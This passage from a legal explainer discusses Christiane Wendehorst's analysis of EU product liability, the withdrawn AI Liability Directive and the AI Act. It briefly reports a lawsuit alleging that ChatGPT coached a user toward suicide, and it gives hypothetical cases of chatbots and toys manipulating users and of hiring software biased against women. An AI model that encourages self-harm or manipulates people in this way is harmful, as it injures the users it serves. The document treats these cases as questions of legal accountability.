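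| Data | Covers damaged files and leaked data, including those of businesses | Covers destroyed or corrupted private data, but not leaks |
| Property | Covers private and business property | Excludes property used only for professional purposes |
| Evidence | Reverses the burden of proof if required records are missing or withheld | Lets courts order disclosure, and presumes a defect if the defendant refuses |
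| Breach of safety duties | Gives victims a separate claim | Contains no separate claim |

The ELI says its work visibly influenced the new directive. The two texts are similar, especially on updates, but the Commission could also draw on the 2019 expert report and many other sources. The final text expressly includes software that customers use over the internet, which settles a question the ELI had raised in its feedback. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

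The directive protects data much less than Wendehorst wanted. Only natural persons can claim for data, and only for data they do not use professionally. The Commission's proposal had included data used for both private and professional purposes, but the final text excludes it. If a defective lamp sets fire to a laptop that a freelance photographer uses for work and family life, the photographer can claim for the laptop but not for a photo archive on it that was used in the same way. Wendehorst had argued that the law should treat lost files like lost paper records if they served the same function, and it is hard to see why the archive should have less protection than the laptop.

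The rules on proof are closer to her view of the cleaning robot. A court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. If the victim still faces excessive difficulties after the disclosure of evidence, for example because the technology is very complex, the victim need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The producer can rebut all these presumptions.

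Wendehorst's team had criticised an earlier version of the last rule. The proposal required only a likelihood, which might mean a probability of 51 per cent, but it also required "sufficiently relevant evidence", which in most countries would mean more than that. The final text omits that phrase. The team had less success with its request that victims be able to obtain evidence before suing, when they need it to decide whom to sue and whether a case is worth bringing. Under the directive, only someone already claiming compensation in court can obtain a disclosure order.

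The new definition of a defect also supports Wendehorst's point about code. Courts ask whether the product offered the safety that the public may expect. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), of which she is one of three main authors, concludes that courts can answer this by looking at how the software behaves, without anyone having to examine the code. It adds that errors are constant and largely unavoidable in software, so courts will have to decide how many are too many. This will be particularly difficult while the technology is improving quickly.

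Businesses have objected to the cost. ECIPE's *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, published by a Brussels think tank, cites a rough Commission estimate that the changes would raise companies' liability insurance premiums by 25 per cent on average. It also argues that insurers may struggle to tell which company in a supply chain carries the greatest risk. The estimate covers several changes together, including the wider range of compensable damage, so it does not show what the easier rules on proof would cost on their own. Part of any increase would also cover losses that victims previously bore themselves.

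### When a chatbot is a product

The new PLD does not cover services as such, which matters for companies that offer AI over the internet. In the United States, thousands of people have sued providers of social media, chatbots and similar products over addiction, depression and suicide. In one case, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into killing himself. Wendehorst and her co-authors wrote their 2026 text because they expected similar claims in Europe.

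They propose to ask who is really using the software. Somebody who buys a car uses it themselves, whereas a taxi company uses the car for its passenger. They would consider who chose the tool, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who is expected to check the result. A person who talks to a companion chatbot does all of these things, so the chatbot is a product, and its provider could be liable if it urged a lonely user to attempt suicide. When a hospital uses AI to look for cancer, the hospital is the user and provides the patient with a service. The patient can still bring a product liability claim against the AI's developer.

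Social media platforms are harder to classify. The European Law Institute thinks a platform's selection of posts may be part of a service, but a platform that developed the selection software itself might be liable as the software's manufacturer. It bases this possible liability on a case in which the EU's Court of Justice applied product liability to a defective fluid that a hospital operator had made for its own use. The Institute acknowledges that the Court may refuse to extend that reasoning to software so closely connected with a service.

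Even if a system is a product, the PLD does not cover mere information. In one of the ELI's examples, a user posts a home remedy for a skin disease and mistypes the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes. A platform that only displays the post is not liable under the PLD when the remedy injures a reader's skin. If the platform's AI writes the same remedy, the platform can be liable, because the injury results from what the software does.

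Claims about suicide also raise a problem of causation, because the user's own decision comes between the software and the harm. Wendehorst and Duller proposed in 2021 that a person's foreseeable reaction to software should count as part of how the software operates, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. The directive does not adopt such a rule, so the question is left to national law, and the same chatbot could lead to compensation in one Member State but not in another.

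### The AI Liability Directive

On the day it proposed the new PLD, the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD), which dealt with fault liability. Shortly before, Wendehorst had written that the economic situation made strict liability unlikely, and had predicted a cautious directive that would harmonise selected issues such as proof of fault. She also warned that the less such a law added to national rules, the more doubtful it would be that the EU needed it at all.

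Her forecast was largely correct, although the Commission concentrated more on causation than on fault. The AILD would have helped victims in two ways. First, a person with a plausible claim that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could have asked a court to order the provider or user to disclose evidence, even before suing if the defendant had already refused a request. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

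The second aid was a rebuttable presumption of causation. Suppose a business failed to install a safety update on its cleaning robot. Under ordinary fault rules, the victim might have to prove that the update would have prevented the accident. Under the AILD, the victim would have had to prove the failure, show that it had probably influenced the robot's behaviour, and prove that this behaviour caused the injury. The court could then have presumed that the failure caused the behaviour. If the robot was not a high-risk system, the presumption would have applied only where the court considered that link excessively difficult to prove.

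In her explainer, Wendehorst had already noted that rules like these would encourage businesses to comply with the AI Act, because a business that could not document its compliance would be in a weak position in court, but that they would leave the accountability gap open. Chapter III of the ELI draft would not have closed that gap either, but it went further than the AILD by creating a uniform European claim and making the company prove its compliance. The AILD would only have made existing national claims easier to prove.

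According to *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, the EU institutions paused discussions of the AILD in 2023 to wait for the AI Act, while work on the PLD continued. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AILD because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so that October.

There was a reasonable case for withdrawing the AILD. The new PLD already made it easier to claim for most physical accidents, and it did so for all products, which avoids the unequal treatment of victims that Koch and colleagues had warned about. The AILD would have given special help only to victims of AI. It would also have left national rules on fault as different as before, and Wendehorst had questioned the need for a new law in that situation.

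The best argument against withdrawing the AILD is that the PLD does not cover discrimination, purely financial loss, or claims against a business that merely uses a defective system. The AILD could have helped with these wherever national law already allowed a claim. Its effect would probably have been modest, because it would have applied only to non-contractual claims, and Wendehorst had pointed out that most disputes over credit, insurance and recruitment arise from a contract or from negotiations for one. The loss of early access to evidence may matter more in practice, since the PLD offers nothing comparable before a lawsuit begins.

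Wendehorst and her co-authors mention the withdrawal in their 2026 text but do not say whether they regret it. They note that the EU legislator did not take up Chapter III and that the EU has no harmonised rules on liability for negligently injuring someone. A victim may still be able to sue a company in a national court for negligently breaking its duties under the AI Act, but national law determines whether the claim succeeds and who has to prove what.

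## Her analysis of the EU AI Act

Wendehorst has studied the AI Act's requirements since the Commission published its draft in April 2021. Later that year she wrote a study for the Austrian consumer ministry, *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act from a consumer policy perspective*. AK EUROPA, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, sent Members of the European Parliament the amendments she had suggested. She considered the draft a landmark, but thought it banned too few practices, neglected consumers and fitted badly with liability law.

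### Product safety law for AI

The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. In *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU* (2024), Wendehorst counts six levels. The highest level covers banned practices, such as collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database. The next covers high-risk systems, which most of the Act's rules address, followed by systems with special transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must know they are dealing with a machine. Two further levels cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose a systemic risk. Most AI systems belong to none of these five levels, and the Act imposes almost no binding duties on them. The levels can overlap, so a high-risk system may also have transparency duties.

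A system can qualify as high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that other EU laws require an outside body to check before sale. It can also qualify if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only helps a judge search a legal database. Providers of high-risk systems, who have heavier duties than deployers, must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure.

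Wendehorst describes this as classic product safety law, which the EU has used for decades for machines and toys. The manufacturer must meet broadly worded requirements, private bodies write the detailed technical standards, and public authorities monitor the market. The AI Act departs from that model by covering fundamental rights risks as well as physical dangers, and by imposing duties on professional users.

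Product safety law normally gives individuals no claims of their own, and neither did the 2021 draft. Wendehorst wanted people to have a right to an explanation of AI-based decisions about them. The final Act includes one for decisions that rely on an Annex III system and have legal or similarly serious effects. It also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, but gives them no right to damages. In 2024, Wendehorst expected compensation to come from the new Product Liability Directive and national fault liability, perhaps supported by the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn.

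The draft Act applied the same requirements to the safety component of a toy robot as to software that ranks job applicants. Wendehorst did not find this particularly convincing, because making a toy safe is very different from making recruitment fair. But she thought a single set of requirements might still be the better choice because they were so general, and the final Act kept the single set.

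She was more critical of how the draft selected high-risk products. Relying on existing product checks usually works for physical dangers, but it can miss fundamental rights risks in consumer goods. One of her examples is a talking doll that might have no sharp edges or toxic paint and still manipulate the child who plays with it.

### The missing general clause

Wendehorst called the draft's list of banned practices "pointillistic" because it consisted of isolated, narrowly defined cases. For example, the draft banned certain kinds of manipulation only if they were likely to cause physical or psychological harm, so a system that manipulated people into ruinous purchases could escape the ban. She wanted a more complete list and, ideally, a general clause for unforeseen cases. The final Act adopted some of her recommendations for consumers.

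| Recommendation in the 2021 study | Final AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|
| Ban manipulation that causes any significant harm, including economic harm | Adopted |
| Protect people with individual, social or economic vulnerabilities | Partly adopted: covers age, disability and a specific social or economic situation |
| Add a flexible clause to the list of bans | Not adopted |
| State that bans in other laws still apply | Adopted |
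| Treat insurance risk assessment as high-risk | Adopted for life and health insurance only |
| Treat personalised pricing as high-risk | Not adopted as a general category |
| Treat AI systems that consumers use themselves as high-risk | Not adopted as a category |
| Let consumer organisations bring collective actions | Adopted |
| Make very large providers manage systemic risks | Partly adopted: applies to providers of certain general-purpose models |

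*The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* pointed out that the draft classified credit scoring as high-risk, but not insurers' risk assessments or personalised pricing. This distinction is hard to justify from a consumer's point of view, since an unfair insurance premium can be as costly as an unfair interest rate. In October 2024 Wendehorst still found several gaps in the final text, according to the University of Vienna's *AI and Consumer Protection* (2024).

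AK EUROPA's *Digital fairness for consumers* (2025) objects that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects only certain groups, although anyone can be manipulated. This is only partly right, because a separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques protects everyone. But both bans require significant harm, and if a shop uses AI to persuade a million customers to overpay by five euros each, each customer's loss may be too small to count as significant.

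The lack of a general clause can leave gaps in the Act's bans, as it did with nudification apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The original bans, which began to apply in February 2025, did not mention these apps. The EU later added a ban on them and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It took effect 22 months after the original bans, on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The Commission can itself add uses to the high-risk list, within the eight areas, but a new ban requires Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

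A general clause might have allowed authorities to act sooner, if it covered humiliation, which Wendehorst counts among the fundamental rights risks. The main argument against such a clause is legal certainty, because companies that engage in a banned practice risk fines of up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover and need to know in advance what the law forbids. EU consumer law deals with a similar problem by combining a list of practices that are always unfair with a general test for other practices, and the ELI recommended the same combination for the Data Act. The AI Act could have done the same and limited fines under the general clause to companies that ignored an order to stop.

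### Biometric recognition

The draft's most disputed ban was on police using AI to identify people in public places in real time, for instance by running live camera footage through facial recognition. In August 2021 the European Parliament published a study by Wendehorst and Duller on such techniques. It also covered biometric categorisation, emotion recognition and brain-computer interfaces (Pingen, *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*, 2021). These techniques use deeply personal data, such as a person's walk, voice or gestures (JD Supra, *European Parliament publishes briefing*).

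Some critics of the draft, including data protection authorities and consumer organisations, wanted to ban most biometric techniques. Others thought data protection law already filled the gaps. Wendehorst's two studies of 2021 took a middle course. They recommended banning total surveillance and certain intrusions into the mind, described in the consumer study as certain processing of brain data. They also proposed a separate part of the Act on "restricted" practices, covering biometric identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. The rules there would resemble Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits the processing of sensitive data unless a specific exception applies, and would bind both the police and businesses that deal with consumers.

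The final Act has no such part and no general ban on total surveillance or the processing of brain data. It bans some biometric practices outright, including using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may still analyse its customers' emotions if it informs them and complies with the high-risk rules and data protection law.

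The police may use real-time identification for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious criminal cases. They generally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. They also need a national law that permits the use, because the AI Act only sets the outer limits.

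In 2024 Wendehorst noted that these provisions mostly set conditions for permitted use, and thought they did not really belong in the chapter on bans. The rules on identifying people later from recordings are in the high-risk chapter, although they also require authorisation in many cases. The separate part she proposed for restricted practices would have kept the two sets of rules together and at least made the Act easier to follow.

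### The three-factor test for an AI system

With few exceptions, the Act's rules apply only to an "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but need not. Wendehorst, who wrote about this definition for a German commentary on the Act that she edits with Mario Martini, thinks almost everything about it is unclear. Ordinary software also derives outputs from inputs, and the words "varying levels" set no minimum for autonomy.

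She developed an alternative with Bernhard Nessler, an AI researcher at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria. They first published it in a German law journal, according to the University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024), and then drafted a version that the European Law Institute (ELI) sent to the Commission in December 2024. According to the ELI's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025), the test has three factors: how much data or expert knowledge went into developing the system, how far the system creates know-how during operation, and how formally indeterminate its outputs are. A system creates know-how during operation if, for example, it searches for the best way to reach a goal instead of carrying out a fixed calculation. Its outputs are formally indeterminate if no exact rule settles which answer is correct.

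All three factors are matters of degree. Groß (2025), in *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)*, applies them to two easy cases. ChatGPT is clearly an AI system because it was trained on enormous amounts of data, adjusts its answers to the conversation, and can respond acceptably in many ways to a request such as writing a poem about a frog. A booking system that follows programmed business rules is not an AI system because it uses no training data, optimises nothing and gives predictable results.

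A grammar checker is harder to classify, but the test identifies which of its features matter. If it merely compares words with a fixed list of errors, it resembles the booking system. If its developers trained it on millions of sentences, it scores highly on data, but it may do little more than a fixed calculation in use, and grammar usually determines whether a verb form is right. If the program also suggests a more elegant style, its outputs become much less determinate.

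The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) instead explain each element of the legal definition and give examples of software that falls outside it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the aim is to separate AI from simpler traditional software. The excluded categories include basic data processing, simple prediction and programs based on classical heuristics, such as a traditional chess program. The three-factor test might well classify the chess program as AI, because the program contains expert knowledge and searches through possible moves, although the rules of the game determine who has won. At the ELI's webinar, Wendehorst and Nessler warned that the guidelines could wrongly classify spelling and grammar checkers as AI.

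Misclassifying a chess program would do little harm, since hardly any of the Act's duties would apply to it. The definition matters more for simple software used to make important decisions. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, discuss COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that technically simple software can still produce high-risk outcomes, and that excluding it could encourage providers to design products to avoid the Act. For instance, a provider might use machine learning to find a set of rules, then sell only the rules. Meinel and colleagues would focus less on technical complexity and more on whether a system has "limited controllability".

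The three-factor test partly addresses this concern. Rules derived from machine learning would count under the first factor because of the data used to derive them, and a prediction of reoffending is formally indeterminate even if the formula is simple. But COMPAS would probably score low on know-how created during operation, a factor that has little to do with the danger of a wrong prediction. For affected people, the Commission's exclusion of simple methods is the greater problem, because it can remove a system from the Act before anyone considers what the system is used for.

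### The Act as a basis for liability

Wendehorst hoped that liability law could build on the AI Act but concluded that the Commission had not drafted the Act with liability in mind. For example, strict liability based on the Act's high-risk category would have covered the wrong devices. Under rules for machinery that the Commission proposed on the same day, a small robot vacuum cleaner could need an outside check because AI performed one of its safety functions, and the AI Act would then automatically treat that AI as high-risk. A toy vehicle could also fall into the high-risk category merely because its producer had departed from a technical standard. But the Act largely left out cars and aircraft, because older safety laws already covered them.

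The category therefore depended partly on inspection procedures as well as danger. It was also designed mainly for providers, whereas strict liability would fall mainly on operators. The draft also had no concept of a backend operator. Wendehorst suggested that either the AI Act or a law on liability should separately identify the systems that create a high physical risk in themselves.

The bans were easier to use as a basis for liability. In Wendehorst's view, anyone who engages in a banned practice should compensate the victims for physical and other harm, even if the breach was neither intentional nor negligent. This gave her another reason to want a general clause, since victims of a harmful practice missing from the list would not get this compensation.

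The duties for high-risk systems caused more difficulty, as her recruitment example shows. An employer's software filters out an applicant who is objectively better qualified than those it recommends. The provider had trained the software on unrepresentative data, in breach of the draft Act. The breach does not prove that the software was defective, because the provider might have corrected the imbalance later, or the software might have rejected the applicant for an unrelated reason. Wendehorst would therefore have the court presume that the software was defective and let the provider try to prove otherwise.

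She reached this result by sorting the Act's requirements according to their purpose. Accuracy, robustness, transparency and human oversight are part of what makes a system safe. Risk management and good training data make a safe system more likely, while documentation and logs help to show afterwards what happened. In her view, only a failure in the first group, such as inaccurate results, should count as a defect in itself. Missing or withheld logs should only make the applicant's case easier to prove, as in her proposals for product liability.

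To allow such a claim, product liability would need what Wendehorst calls "fundamental rights safety", which would extend the usual test for a defect from physical safety to fundamental rights. Recruitment software with a strong bias against women, for example, would be defective because it is less accurate than people can reasonably expect, and the provider could be liable to the women it wrongly rejected. The employer might also be liable under Wendehorst's proposal for vicarious liability.

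She acknowledged that such a scheme would be hard to design. The draft referred to "adverse impact" on fundamental rights without stating which results providers had to prevent. Anti-discrimination law provides a standard for biased software, but not for arbitrary rejections, such as one based on the layout of a CV. Courts would have to decide how much arbitrariness applicants must accept, given that human recruiters also make some arbitrary decisions. The applicant would also have to show that the rejection caused a loss, which is difficult if dozens of people applied for the same job.

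The 2024 PLD's presumption of a defect after a breach of safety rules resembles her solution, but the PLD does not cover the rejected applicant's loss. The final AI Act also softened the duty. Training data need only be "sufficiently representative" and free of errors "to the best extent possible", which makes a breach harder to prove.

The duty does not apply yet. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed amendments to simplify the Act's implementation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amended rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a job applicant rejected by biased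 software cannot rely on a breach of the Act's data requirements, even in a country whose courts would accept such a breach as evidence of fault.
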